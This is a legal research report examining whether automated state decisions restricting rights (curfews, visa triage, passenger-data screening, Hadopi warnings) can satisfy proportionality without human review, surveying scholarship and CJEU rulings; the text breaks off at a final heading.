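# Can a restriction of constitutional rights be proportionate when no person makes or continuously monitors the decision?

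## What does proportionality require, and when is a decision made without a person?

Proportionality is the test that courts in much of the world apply when a state restricts a constitutional right. Most such rights have limits. A state may ban a march or keep records of who flew where if it has a good enough reason and restricts freedom no more than that reason justifies. Courts developed the test around decisions made by people. States now also use software to sort visa applicants, score air passengers for risk and issue permits, sometimes without an official ever opening the file. Whether a restriction made this way can be proportionate depends on what the test requires and what a person would have done in making the decision.

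The proportionality test had spread from Germany across Europe and to Canada, Israel, South Africa and New Zealand by the end of the 1990s, according to *Proportionality Balancing and Global Constitutionalism* (Stone Sweet and Mathews, 2008). Courts in the United States instead sort cases into three tiers of review (rational basis, intermediate and strict scrutiny), although *All Things in Proportion* (Mathews and Stone Sweet) finds core elements of proportionality in all three.

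### Interference and legal basis

Lawyers call any state measure that limits a protected right an interference. An interference may be justified, but the state must provide the justification.

In April 2021 the German parliament enacted a curfew against Covid-19. Once a city or district had recorded more than 100 new infections per 100,000 inhabitants over seven days, on three consecutive days, the curfew began there two days later. Nobody could then be outside residential premises between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m. without a listed reason. No official had to order the curfew for a district or for an individual.

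In *Federal pandemic emergency brake I (curfews and contact restrictions)* (2021), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court first asked whether a night curfew interfered with physical liberty at all, since nobody was locked in and the only penalty was a fine. It held that psychological pressure is enough if its effect is comparable to that of physical force. The curfew met this test because it covered almost a third of the day and the authorities could easily monitor it. It also interfered with family life, because couples who lived apart could not travel to each other at night. It still fell some way short of house arrest, because people could choose which home to stay in and there were many exemptions.

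Under the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, a restriction must have a legal basis before its proportionality is assessed. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for EU institutions, sets out the order of questions in its *Guidelines on assessing the proportionality of measures that limit the fundamental rights* (2019). A law must provide for the restriction, and people must be able to find that law and foresee its consequences for them. If they cannot, the measure is unlawful and the analysis stops. The restriction must also respect the essence of the right. Interferences with absolute rights, such as the right not to suffer torture, are not assessed for proportionality, so no procedure, human or automatic, can make them proportionate.

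The Federal Constitutional Court's curfew ruling bears directly on automation, because it held that parliament may restrict movement directly, without an official applying the law to each person. The German constitution allows restrictions of liberty only "pursuant to a law", which can be read as requiring parliament to write the law and an official to apply it. The court rejected that reading, under which a curfew that applies itself would be unconstitutional. For full deprivation of liberty, however, the constitution requires a judge's prior authorisation. German law therefore does require a human decision for imprisonment, but the requirement comes from an express rule, not from proportionality.

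### The four steps

A restriction must first pursue an aim that the constitution permits. Parliament wanted to protect life and health and to keep hospitals from being overwhelmed, which are clearly legitimate aims. The judges still checked whether parliament had a sound factual basis for believing in the danger.

The next requirement is suitability, a low bar that a measure meets if it helps to achieve its aim. The curfew was mainly meant to support a limit on private gatherings, under which a household could meet only one other person. Guests have to cross public space to reach a gathering and get home, so a ban on being outside at night would prevent some visits and shorten others. Experts had not settled how much curfews help to contain the virus. The court accepted that uncertainty because there was no sign that the curfew was useless or made things worse.

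Necessity is a stricter test. The Federal Constitutional Court's press release on the case, *Unsuccessful constitutional complaints regarding curfews and contact restrictions* (2021), gives the clearest wording: a restriction fails if another means would clearly work as well and would limit the right less. The judges considered replacing the curfew with night-time checks on private gatherings. Such checks might have worked as well, but only if they covered the whole country and officers entered people's homes, so they would not have limited the right less. The same comparison arises for any automated restriction, because a version that involves a person is nearly always among the alternatives.

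The last step is balancing, where the court asks whether the gain justifies the burden on the person. The judges gave the burden real weight because the curfew disrupted the lives of vast numbers of people, applied to them largely indiscriminately and came on top of other restrictions. They weighed this against the danger to life and several features that made the curfew less burdensome. It applied during hours when most people sleep, lasted about two months at most and lapsed where infections dropped. People could still go out to work, to care for children or relatives, to deal with a medical emergency or, until midnight, to exercise alone. A general clause also covered unlisted reasons of similar weight, which left room to balance interests in individual cases. The court found the curfew proportionate but added that extensive curfews are an option only in extreme danger.

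In spring 2020, a related Bavarian rule forbade people to leave home merely to linger outdoors, even alone or with their own household. Germany's Federal Administrative Court found the rule disproportionate in November 2022, and the Bavarian state government (2023) then invited people to reclaim their fines.

Courts do not always follow this sequence. Some, including the EU's, normally skip the separate question about the aim, as Stone Sweet and Mathews note, and the EDPS treats necessity and proportionality as two different tests. These are mostly differences in labelling. De Hert makes a more serious complaint in *Proportionality in modern regulatory states confused about priorities* (2024). He argues that scholars describe a structured test, while European judges often reason without much structure and let their prior preferences influence what they call balancing. If he is right, the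 human standard for judging a machine's decisions is itself rather loose.

### A law and a single measure under it

One can ask whether a law is proportionate or whether a single measure under it is, and the answers can differ because a sensible law can produce a harsh result in an unusual case.

In *Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2022), the UK Supreme Court considered whether a law can be proportionate without an assessment of each case. A bill created protest-free zones around abortion clinics and made it an offence to try to influence patients there, with no defence of reasonable excuse. The Attorney General objected that without such a defence no court could assess proportionality in the individual case. The objection relied on an earlier judgment in which the same court had called proportionality a "fact-specific enquiry", which many lawyers had taken as a universal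 rule. The court said they were mistaken, because courts often decide whether a rule is proportionate as a matter of general principle, and a general law can be drafted so that its application to individuals will be proportionate without a fresh assessment each time. It cited the European Court of Human Rights, which accepts general measures even where they lead to "individual hard cases".

How strictly a court reviews a law also depends on when the challenge comes. If someone challenges a law before anybody has applied it, the UK Supreme Court will strike it down only if no facts would allow it to be applied compatibly with rights. Surviving that challenge shows fairly little about whether any particular application is compatible with rights.

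The German Federal Constitutional Court acknowledged that when parliament imposes a general rule directly, the people affected have little chance to be heard beforehand, and there is "less opportunity to take the particularities of the individual case into account". It accepted these drawbacks because the realistic alternative, a government ordinance, would have been just as general, and because anyone in doubt could still ask an administrative court to declare whether the curfew or one of its exemptions applied to them.

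Software can be used at either level. Under the curfew, one rule took effect for everybody in a district when a number crossed a threshold. A risk-scoring system instead picks out individual travellers. The state then needs either reasons that apply to the particular traveller or a general justification strong enough to cover false positives, the people the system flags wrongly.

### Degrees of human involvement

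"Without a person" can describe quite different arrangements.

| Degree | What the person does | Does a person assess the case before the measure takes effect? |
|---|---|---|
| A person decides | Weighs the facts and chooses the outcome, perhaps with a machine's output in the file | Yes |
| Prior human review | Examines the machine's result in the individual case and confirms or rejects it | Yes |
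| Continuous supervision | Watches the system while it runs and can stop or override it | Not necessarily |
| Later human review | Examines the case after the measure has taken effect, usually on complaint | No |
| System audit only | Checks the whole system from time to time, never a single case | No |
| None | Nothing, once the system is running | No |

A fully automated decision takes effect before any person has assessed the case. People may still be involved, such as a supervisor at a screen, an annual auditor or an appeals officer. These roles don't rank neatly from less to more oversight. A supervisor may watch thousands of results without studying any, while an appeals officer studies one closely, but only after the harm has occurred.

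A single system can also occupy several rows. *When Is a Decision Automated?* (Palmiotto, 2024) discusses the example of ETIAS, the EU's travel authorisation scheme for visitors who need no visa. Under its rules, the system checks each applicant against databases, a watchlist and risk indicators. If nothing matches, it issues the authorisation without involving an official. If something matches, an official in a member state examines the application by hand and decides, so no refusal is fully automated.

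EU laws also require different people to be involved at different stages. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, generally prohibits decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that rest solely on automated processing. It makes exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by EU or national law, but the people affected can then generally demand human intervention and contest the result. The EU's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that a person can oversee them effectively and override them if necessary.

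### When an official signs and the machine settles the case

The GDPR's prohibition applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation might try to avoid it by adding an official at the end of the process. But guidelines from European data protection authorities do not count a "token gesture" as human involvement. The official must have the authority and competence to change the result and must consider all the relevant data. The EU Court of Justice has gone further for credit scores, treating the score itself as an automated decision where it plays a "determining role" in whether a bank lends.

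Palmiotto thinks that even this generous reading leaves out most of what happens. She worked from Derya Ozkul's survey of the systems that European migration and asylum authorities use. The only fully automated decisions she found were favourable ones, such as approvals of residence permits in Norway, which restrict nobody's rights. The restrictions came from systems with an official somewhere in the process, and she sorts these by what the officials do with the output.

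In automated triage, the output determines how officials process a case. From 2015 to 2020, the UK Home Office used a tool that sorted visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and officers scrutinised those rated riskier more closely. Applicants of certain nationalities were more likely to be refused and waited longer. When campaigners sued, the Home Office replied that the tool was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". It withdrew the tool before any court could rule on that defence.

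In automated suspicion, a system's output marks someone out for investigation. Since 2019 the Home Office has used a tool that sorts couples into green and red to detect sham marriages. A red result could lead to interviews, home visits and a delay of up to seventy days before the wedding. Officials formally chose each of those steps and decided the case at the end. But officers who ask about a couple's sex life interfere with private life even if the Home Office later clears the couple. The interference itself must be proportionate, so "the tool does not decide" is a weak answer here.

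Automated evidence is output used to prove a fact, and an official who accepts it as fact has little left to decide. The Home Office accused tens of thousands of students of cheating in an English test because voice-recognition software indicated that they had. It cancelled visas, and detained and deported some of the students. Audits later found many errors in the software. *Preserving Public Values in The Automated State* (Menéndez González and Syrrakos, 2024) traces the failure to the suitability step, because the Home Office never directly examined whether the technology could do what its provider promised.

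Palmiotto drew her categories from migration and asylum alone, and she invites specialists in other fields to test them. An officer who sees a red flag may disregard it, but a signature on the file does not show whether officers actually do so.

### Three claims about people

Someone who objects that a restriction "needs a human" may be making any of these claims:

1. A person must decide. No restriction of a right is proportionate unless a person has assessed the individual case before it takes effect.
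2. A person must supervise all the time. A system may decide cases, but only while somebody watches it and can stop or override it.
3. A person must be involved at some point, whether by writing the rule, auditing the system or hearing a complaint.

Possible requirements for human involvement differ in strength. If a person must make the decision, every fully automated restriction is unlawful, however good the system and however generous the right of appeal. If a person must supervise continuously, automated restrictions are lawful only while someone is monitoring them, so an agency could not leave a system running overnight and deal with complaints in the morning. Requiring human involvement at some point rules out very little, since people write the statute and choose the software for almost any system. To rule out much more, the requirement has to specify when a person is involved and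 what that person can change.

Requiring a person to decide each case and requiring constant supervision both involve a person at some point, but neither requirement implies the other. Officials can decide every case while nobody monitors the software that informs them, and a supervisor can monitor software all day without assessing a case. Appeals are also a separate requirement. An argument for them does not establish that a person must make the initial decision, and a court that allows a system to run without constant monitoring has not thereby allowed it to run without appeals.

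The German curfew is hard to reconcile with the view that a person must always decide. It confined people at night and passed all four steps of the proportionality test, although nobody had assessed their cases first. One can reply that members of parliament did the balancing, but they weighed the rule rather than individual cases. A better reply is that the curfew treated everyone in a district alike, whereas when a system singles out one traveller, the restriction may require reasons that no general rule can supply in advance.

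## Who has studied this question, and what answers have they given?

Lawyers have written a lot about human oversight of automated decisions and even more about proportionality, but few have connected the two. The most direct attempt is *Discretion, automation, and proportionality* by Enqvist and Naarttijärvi (2023), legal scholars at Umeå University in Sweden. They ask what proportionality requires of public administration when software does part of the work. They conclude that proportionality is a reason to keep human oversight, and that the overseer's job is harder than most participants in the debate assume.

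### Four stages of proportionality

Constitutional law, human rights law, administrative law and data protection law each have their own version of the proportionality principle. Drawing on all four, Enqvist and Naarttijärvi identify four stages at which the question of proportionality arises: legislative, system, decision and ex post (after the event). Each stage has different implications for discretion, meaning an official's legal freedom to choose the outcome of an individual case, and therefore for how far automation can go. Cases already described show how the answer can differ between stages.

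At the legislative stage, the question is whether the law itself strikes a fair balance. Most of the argument about the German curfew was about this stage, because parliament had left officials almost nothing to decide. That also made the curfew easy to automate, since an infection count and a calendar were enough to start it. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) uses the term "definitional balancing" for this kind of weighing, in which a constitutional court weighs competing rights in general terms and the result guides later cases. The paper contrasts this with case-by-case balancing but holds that both require proportionality analysis. If so, proportionality does not by definition require assessing each person individually. A law that gives officials discretion, however, leaves part of the balancing until someone applies it. If software applies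 the law, that part must be done elsewhere or it will not be done.

The system stage concerns the tool. The UK Home Office's voice-recognition software failed at this stage, even if the rule against cheating in English tests was sound. According to *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026), a proper assessment requires the institution to support the benefit it claims with evidence about the use it proposes. If the benefit depends on inferring something about a person, uncertainty about that inference counts against the measure's suitability. The institution also has to compare the tool with existing practice and less intrusive alternatives, and examine who bears the errors. Deployment can also distort later evaluations, because it affects whose outcomes can be studied. For example, a tool that sends only flagged couples to interview will mostly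 produce evidence about those couples. Janjeva, Calder and Oswald (2023) built a framework for assessing one part of this, the privacy intrusion that automated analytics cause in British policing and national security.

At the decision stage, the overseer considers whether the outcome is proportionate for this person, and at the ex post stage, someone reviews a decision already taken. Oversight becomes more demanding at these stages. Enqvist and Naarttijärvi say that proportionality calls for "contextual awareness" and for control over whether the output is proportionate. An official can often confirm from the screen that a name matches a watchlist. To judge whether refusing travel is proportionate, the same official may need to know that the applicant is going to a funeral, which the system may never have collected.

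This conclusion is more modest than a requirement that a person must decide. The two authors call proportionality "another driver" of keeping human oversight, which gives a reason for oversight but does not make every unsupervised restriction unlawful. Their argument is also weaker where the legislature has legitimately settled the balance for everyone, as with the curfew. Where it does apply, it suggests that a person should examine each case, since someone watching a stream of results for anomalies could hardly control the proportionality of each one.

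Their chapter came out of a project that Umeå University ran from 2021 to 2024 on decisions that officials and software make together, with a focus on areas affecting fundamental rights. The team also included the lawyer Therese Enarsson. When the university introduced the team in *New project will analyse human and artificial decision making*, Naarttijärvi warned that many legal uncertainties and risks remain even when such systems operate with some human control. The group has therefore never treated the presence of a person as the solution. But it mainly studies joint decisions, so a restriction that takes effect with nobody involved is at the edge of its work.

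In a separate article on Swedish social security, Enqvist argues that agencies should balance automated eligibility checks with room for claimants to present their case in free text, and should keep assessing how digital services affect claimants. Free text matters for proportionality because neither a human nor an automated reviewer can weigh a circumstance that the claimant had no space to mention on the form.

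### What discretion is for

In *Proceduralizing control and discretion* (2020), Riikka Koulu, a legal scholar at the University of Helsinki, asks what would be lost if humans oversaw decisions instead of making them. She answers that we would lose discretion, which supplies proportionality and common sense and prevents gross miscarriages of justice. We would also lose the encounter with a human decision-maker, which gives people the sense that somebody has heard them. Koulu uses "proportionality" loosely, to mean something close to good judgement, and does not work through the four steps of the proportionality test. Suksi's *The Rule of Law and Automated Decision-Making*, which contains Enqvist and Naarttijärvi's chapter, also has a chapter on legislating for a "right to a human face".

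She criticizes EU policy, in particular the European Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI, which listed four forms of human oversight: human review before a decision takes effect (as when a social security application is rejected), human review afterwards (as when a credit card application is refused), continuous supervision with a stop button, and constraints built into the design, such as making a driverless car hand control back to the driver in certain situations.

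Koulu criticizes the policy for specifying little about how the person and the system must interact for any of these to protect anybody. Without that, oversight risks becoming an "empty procedural shell" that justifies automation and does nothing for rights.

She argues that policymakers like oversight anyway because it is easy to add to an existing institution and easy to prove, since a log will show that a user pressed the button. Doing it well is much harder. People get bored with monitoring, grow numb to alerts and defer to the machine. They may also take the blame when the machine fails, a position that the researcher Madeleine Elish has called the "moral crumple zone".

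Koulu is equally wary of romanticising the official. Decrees, internal guidelines and office habits narrowed officials' choices long before computers did, and courts and agencies already make many routine decisions that need no discretion. In such cases, she writes, "The human is already out of the loop." This weakens the case for requiring a person to make every decision, because an official who signs a template contributes little. In her account, discretion and the encounter become decisive when the circumstances are exceptional and the standard routine does not fit.

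That seems right, but somebody or something has to notice that a case is exceptional. A system that refers unusual cases to an official can refer only those its designers taught it to recognise as unusual. The problem is worse on Koulu's own account, in which automation moves decisions from the officials who meet the public to the people who set the parameters, who are still involved but have never seen the case.

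She concludes that oversight alone is unlikely to fix the problems of automation, and that turning decision-makers into overseers may speed up the loss of discretion. Her argument is mostly conceptual, drawing on legal theory and on studies of office computing from the 1970s and 1980s. She calls for empirical research on how legal decision-makers work with software day to day.

### Can software exercise discretion?

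Some legislators have excluded discretionary decisions from full automation. Since 2017, Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed a fully automated administrative act (a binding official decision in an individual case) only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Hirvonen (2022) explains in *Regulating Automated Decision-Making in the Public Sector* that Finland's later bill similarly limited full automation to rule-based decisions.

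This approach makes sense because the legislature has already done the balancing when a statute dictates the outcome, while an official must still do some when the statute leaves a choice. But a dictated outcome can be very harsh for a person in unusual circumstances, and a legislature that wants more automation can remove the obstacle to automation by writing stricter statutes that leave no discretion. This distinction determines which decisions software may take under current law, but it does not show that taking them without a person is proportionate.

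Covilla, in *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Discretion*, finds no general prohibition on AI in discretionary decisions in the EU, the United States or Spain, and says authorities can use it where the discretion involves correlations. He would adapt the duty of care, the duty to give reasons and judicial review to AI. McCann (2023), in *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State*, denies that an algorithm is a site of discretion. For him the danger is that automation changes the relationships between the people and institutions around it in ways that can reduce discretion and human commitment. On that view, one should ask whose discretion has shrunk rather than whether a machine exercises discretion well.

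Herwig Hofmann comes closest to saying that a machine could do the balancing. In *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) in EU Public Law* (2024), he writes that balancing and its justification "can be programmed". The software would have to show in each case how it found a proportionate solution, by comparing alternative outcomes and documenting why a milder measure would not be enough. He says today's AI systems generally do not provide this information. Formal models of the reasoning exist, including one in *The Logic of Proportionality* (2013). The legislature must also set the essential criteria itself and may not leave a tool to take balancing decisions about basic values. Self-learning systems fit badly with that requirement because they can change their criteria or the weights they attach to them.

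Hofmann is also sceptical of human review. To catch an error, a person must either understand the system in depth or know the facts of the case independently of it. But officials will struggle to collect data outside the system, and they take a personal risk by overriding it. His analysis leaves it unclear whether either the machine or the official can meet the requirements of proportionality.

He also suggests that "ongoing supervision" could become a general requirement for automated systems. His examples fall short of constant supervision. They include regular re-examination of criteria and databases, and at least monthly monitoring of the contractor that runs the EU's biometric border system. In the terms used so far, these are system audits, and an agency could carry them out faithfully while nobody watched the system overnight. Menéndez González and Syrrakos similarly write that monitoring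 after deployment "seems necessary", because proportionality is traditionally assessed in light of the circumstances in which the state adopts a measure, whereas digital tools and their settings change quickly afterwards. This is a good reason to repeat the assessment, but not to supervise the system constantly.

### Deciding, overseeing and correcting

Much of the confusion comes from writers using "oversight" for quite different jobs. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) distinguishes a human "in the loop", without whom no decision can ordinarily be made, from a human "on the loop", who can intervene but need not take part in every case. It proposes using "oversight" only for the second role.

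An official who approves every output without checking it is in the loop but oversees nothing, and an attentive supervisor who approves no individual decisions may protect people better. The paper uses this distinction between being in the loop and overseeing to explain how the GDPR's ban on decisions based solely on automated processing differs from the AI Act's requirement of effective oversight. It interprets the GDPR's ban as requiring a person in the decision chain. By the same definition, the role that Enqvist and Naarttijärvi describe is a hybrid. They call it oversight, but an overseer who controls the proportionality of the output would often have to do much of what a decision-maker does.

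Widlak, van Eck and Peeters, in *Towards Principles of Good Digital Administration*, focus on what happens after a decision. They worry that automating the discretion of front-line officials makes an administration less able to reconcile general rules with fairness in the individual case. They also worry that opaque procedures and data sharing make it hard for citizens to defend themselves. To secure proportionality, they propose a central mechanism for correcting errors. This is attractive when a wrong entry has passed through several agencies, because an official at the last agency may have no power to change the record at the first. But correction comes after the harm, so it will not satisfy those who think a person must assess the case beforehand.

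Other recent work calls for better oversight but does not base the call on the proportionality test. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* calls for continuous and rigorous assessment of whether human control is effective, which amounts to auditing the overseers as well as the software. Ljungholm (2026), drawing partly on the Dutch welfare-fraud system SyRI and the Home Office's visa tool, still asked legislators to define "meaningful human oversight".

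### Where the authors stand

None of these authors argues that proportionality always requires a person to decide. Here is how they line up against the three claims.

| Work | What a person should do | Nearest claim | Is proportionality the reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enqvist and Naarttijärvi | Oversee with knowledge of the context and control whether outputs are proportionate | Between "must decide" and "must be involved at some point" | Yes |
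| Koulu | Exercise real discretion, above all in exceptional cases | "Must decide", for those cases | In part, alongside due process and the sense of being heard |
| Hofmann | Write the essential criteria into law, re-examine the system and review results | "Must be involved at some point" | In part, alongside EU limits on delegating power |
| Widlak and colleagues | Correct errors through a central mechanism | "Must be involved at some point" | Yes |
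| Menéndez González and Syrrakos | Monitor after deployment | "Must be involved at some point" | Yes |
| *Constitutive vs. Corrective* | Monitor and intervene effectively | Defines the supervisor's role without making it a condition of every restriction | No |

No one in this literature really defends the claim that proportionality requires a person to supervise all the time, and no one has carefully argued against it. Nobody seems to have asked whether a restriction could be disproportionate solely because no person controls the system, even if the law is clear, the system is accurate and complaints are heard promptly.

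The literature on this question is smaller than it may appear, because some work addresses only related questions. Warthon (2024), in *Restricting access to AI decision-making in the public interest*, applies proportionality to the state's refusal to explain fully automated government decisions, for instance to stop people gaming the system, rather than to the decisions themselves. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) objects to automated decisions without meaningful human intervention on grounds of accountability, transparency and dignity. It treats excessive data collection as a separate wrong and applies proportionality only to that. Smuha (2024), in *From Rule of Law to Algorithmic Rule by Law*, examines more broadly how public authorities' reliance on algorithmic regulation can harm each of six principles that make up the rule of law in the EU.

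Enqvist and Naarttijärvi separate the four stages, but it is unclear whether strength at one can make up for weakness at another, for example whether a precise statute and a fast appeal could together excuse the lack of any human assessment in between. The necessity step has received surprisingly little attention, although it most directly tests whether the same system would work equally well and burden people less if an official reviewed each case beforehand. No one appears to have tested whether officials can do the demanding job that Enqvist and Naarttijärvi give them. Judging whether an outcome is proportionate is a different skill from spotting a machine's mistake, so an official who is good at one might be poor at the other.

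## What has the EU Court of Justice said about human review?

Between 2017 and 2024 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled four times on software that searches the personal data of very large numbers of people. Each time it required a person to check at least some of the results before the state acted on them. In the first three rulings, the main reason was to catch the software's errors. In the 2024 ruling, the Court held that a person must weigh the competing interests.

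All four cases concern the rights to privacy and data protection in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. The CJEU has consistently held that a public authority interferes with these rights as soon as it receives someone's data, regardless of what it then does with the data or whether the person suffers any inconvenience. Part of the interference therefore happens before the software flags anybody, and checking the flagged cases cannot undo it.

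### Catching the software's errors

Airlines keep a passenger name record (PNR) for every passenger's booking, including the itinerary, contact details and means of payment. The EU negotiated an agreement under which Canada would receive these records for flights from Europe. Canadian software would compare them with databases and pre-set models before the passengers landed. The CJEU (2017) examined the draft agreement in its Opinion 1/15.

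The Court readily accepted that Canada's use of the records was suitable for its purpose. The European Commission reported that it had led to 178 arrests among the 28 million people who flew between the EU and Canada in a single year. The Court was more concerned about accuracy. The software worked from unverified data, so its results were bound to include errors, as the Commission and the French government conceded at the hearing. The Court held that someone must re-examine each positive result "by non-automated means" before Canada took any measure against the passenger, and that the measure could not rest "solely and decisively" on the automated result.

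The CJEU derived this requirement from Article 15 of the draft agreement, which barred Canada from taking decisions with significant adverse effects solely on the basis of automated processing. The opinion does not settle what the Charter would require if a scheme's founding text never mentioned human involvement. The Court also wanted the periodic joint review of the agreement to cover the models, criteria and databases, and to take account of statistics and international research. The later rulings always combine this kind of system audit with the check on individual results.

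In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the Court considered a French intelligence law that let the authorities require telecoms operators to run software that searched users' traffic and location data for connections that might indicate a terrorist threat. Officials collected data on particular people only later, under a separate provision. The Court held that the scan was itself an interference with rights, however officials used the data afterwards, and that it was likely to deter people from expressing themselves freely.

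The Court accepted such scanning only while a state faced a serious threat to national security that was genuine and present or foreseeable, and only under review by a court or an independent body with binding powers. A person also had to re-examine any match before the authorities acted on it, for example by collecting that user's data in real time. The EU directive on privacy in electronic communications, which governed the case, has no clause on automated decisions, but the Court applied its reasoning from the Canadian opinion by analogy. It therefore required human re-examination even though the directive did not.

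Under this ruling, nobody reviews the users whose data produces no match, but the Court still regards the analysis of their data as an interference. It therefore allowed the state, within narrow limits, to restrict the rights of a whole population without anyone assessing each case.

### Five people in six

The Court reviewed the EU's own passenger screening system in a case from Belgium. Under a 2016 directive, each member state runs a passenger information unit, which receives the booking records of everyone on flights into and out of the EU. Software compares the records with databases and with "pre-determined criteria", profiles that officials draw from past investigations and intelligence. The Ligue des droits humains, a human rights association, challenged the Belgian law implementing the directive, and the Belgian Constitutional Court sent ten questions to the CJEU.

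In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022) the CJEU called the EU's system for screening air passenger data "continuous, untargeted and systematic" surveillance. It upheld the Passenger Name Record Directive, but only on a narrow reading. Part of the difficulty was the number of false positives. According to a Commission working document, staff at the passenger information units checked the people whom the software flagged in 2018 and 2019, and at least five in six had been flagged wrongly.

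That figure consists of matches that reviewers rejected, so it suggests that they did not simply approve the software's matches without checking them. It does not show whether they were right about the matches they confirmed, and it cannot include dangerous passengers whom the software missed.

The Court considered the errors under suitability, which it calls "appropriateness". It found that false positives and missed offenders could limit the system's suitability but did not make it unsuitable, because the software had identified some passengers who did present a risk. It added that suitability "essentially depends" on the proper functioning of the human check that follows. Human review is therefore part of what makes the measure suitable, as well as a protection for the individual at the balancing step. Without it, a system that is wrong about at least five in six of the people it flags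 might fail before the balancing step.

If human review is needed because the software makes errors, that need should shrink as the errors become rarer. If only one in a hundred flagged passengers were flagged wrongly, instead of five in six, the software's suitability would depend far less on the reviewers. The directive would still expressly require individual review by non-automated means, but the argument from suitability can't by itself establish that a person must always be involved.

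The Court said that staff must examine every match individually, both to find false positives and to exclude discriminatory results. They may pass a passenger's data to the police or another competent authority only if the review gives them grounds for a reasonable suspicion of terrorism or serious crime. Member states must give them clear rules and objective criteria for the review, and the units must keep records of it. The authority that receives the data may not take an adverse decision on the automated result alone. If the human review and the automated result differ, the authority must, where applicable, prefer the human review. Two sets of officials therefore consider a flagged passenger's case before the state takes any adverse decision.

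The passenger must also be able to challenge the outcome. The CJEU held that passengers must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work well enough to decide whether to sue, although the authorities need not disclose the criteria at that stage. If the case reaches court, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and how the software applies them. The passenger must be able to do the same unless state security is at risk. Data protection officers and national supervisory authorities monitor whether the processing is lawful, and states must give them the staff and money to do it.

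In this scheme, the people who review the matches work for the unit that runs the software. The Court was stricter about later requests for stored passenger data. According to the CJEU's press release on the case (2022), a court or an independent administrative authority must generally approve those requests in advance, except in urgent cases. "Human review" can thus mean review by someone in the same unit or by an outsider with power to refuse, and this difference became important in the 2024 case.

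### How many errors are too many?

In *Automated predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains* (2023), published on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog, Christian Thönnes and Niovi Vavoula call the passenger ruling a landmark but find large gaps in it. They object that the Court named false positives as a potential obstacle to proportionality but never said when a system produces too many. They also object that it did not address the fact that searching for very few offenders among hundreds of millions of passengers makes a high error rate almost inevitable.

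The ruling gives a partial answer, since the Court evidently accepted that five in six matches were wrong while people were checking them. EDRi, a network of European digital rights organisations, thought that absurd, and argued in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court* that the figure should have been "ample evidence" that the automated analysis was unsuitable.

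EDRi and the Court disagree because EDRi assessed the software alone, while the Court assessed it together with its reviewers. On the Court's view, a false match does limited harm if someone discards it in time. That is reasonable, but the Court itself noted that each match leads to a careful analysis of the passenger's data. The review that makes the system suitable despite its false matches also subjects innocent people to closer scrutiny, and the Court did not consider whether this would become disproportionate if it affected enough of them.

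Thönnes and Vavoula also doubt that the check will work as the Court imagines. The Court left the rules for human review to the member states with little guidance, and Thönnes and Vavoula question whether officials who face thousands of false matches can seriously examine each one. They worry about selective adherence, the tendency to accept a machine's result when it fits one's prejudices. They think this may be harder to detect than automation bias, especially if the authorities that receive a match share the prejudices of the unit that sent it. Review could then clear some travellers of false suspicion but not members of an unpopular minority.

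### Why the software may not teach itself

The directive allows only "pre-determined" criteria. The CJEU read that word as ruling out artificial intelligence in self-learning systems that can, without human intervention or review, change the assessment process, particularly the criteria that produce a match and their weights.

The Court also reasoned that, because such technology is opaque, nobody may be able to find out why a program flagged a particular passenger. The individual review would then lose its point, since the official would have nothing to examine beyond a name and a result. The passenger might also lose the right to an effective remedy under Article 47 of the Charter, because it is hard to challenge a result as discriminatory without knowing what produced it. The duty to have people review results therefore also limits which software the state may use.

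Thönnes and Vavoula note that how far the limit reaches is open to debate. The Court's wording seems to allow a model that learned from data but that its developers froze before use, and perhaps one whose updates a person approves. The Court's concern about opacity would apply to both, because a frozen model can be just as hard to understand as one that keeps changing. Outside passenger screening, the relevant law may not contain the word "pre-determined", in which case any similar limit would have to rest on the argument about remedies.

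### France's three warnings

The 2024 case was about people who share films and music online without permission. France set up an authority, Hadopi, to deter them. Arcom, a broader media regulator, took over its work in 2022. Rights holders' organisations monitor file-sharing networks and record the IP addresses (numbers that identify internet connections) from which people offer protected works. They send reports to the authority, which asks the internet provider for the subscriber's name and contact details.

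The authority then sends a warning. If the same connection turns up again within six months, it can send a second warning with proof of receipt. After a further infringement within a year, it tells the subscriber that prosecution is possible, and it may refer the case to the public prosecutor. The offence is usually failing to secure one's connection, because nobody can technically verify that the subscriber made the download. La Quadrature du Net's *Hadopi (2009–2026)* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €1,500, or €3,000 for a repeat offence.

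According to TorrentFreak's *Anti-Piracy Program Accused of Violating Citizens' Fundamental Rights*, Hadopi sent 12.7 million warnings between 2010 and 2020. That is more than 3,000 a day. Hadopi's staff checked incoming reports by largely automated means and did not assess the facts.

La Quadrature du Net and three other associations challenged the decree behind this system before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. Precedent favoured them, as the CJEU had called it "essential" that a court or an independent body approve access to traffic and location data beforehand. The French judges were concerned that reviewing every request would prevent the authority from doing its job. According to the Conseil d'État's later decision (2026), they asked the CJEU in July 2021 whether the review could be automated, if need be under the supervision of an internal service with guarantees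 of independence from the officials who make the requests.

The full court of the CJEU, which sits only in rare cases according to EDRi's *CJEU saved the HADOPI* (2025), decided *La Quadrature du Net II* (2024). It first considered whether the system needed prior review. It applied proportionality to the safeguards themselves, so a more serious interference requires stronger safeguards. The Court requires prior review only when access to data risks a serious interference, meaning that the authority could draw precise conclusions about someone's private life and perhaps build a detailed profile.

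Learning who pays for an internet connection is not, in principle, a serious interference. But the authority also knows which works the subscriber allegedly shared, and it learns more with each new allegation. A few titles can reveal someone's politics or sexual orientation. The Court concluded that a court or an independent body must give approval before the authority links a subscriber's identity to the title of a work for a third time, and therefore before it sends the letter about possible prosecution. The first two warnings need no such approval. The Court acknowledged that this division also keeps the procedure workable, given the huge number of requests at the early stages.

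### A balance that needs a person

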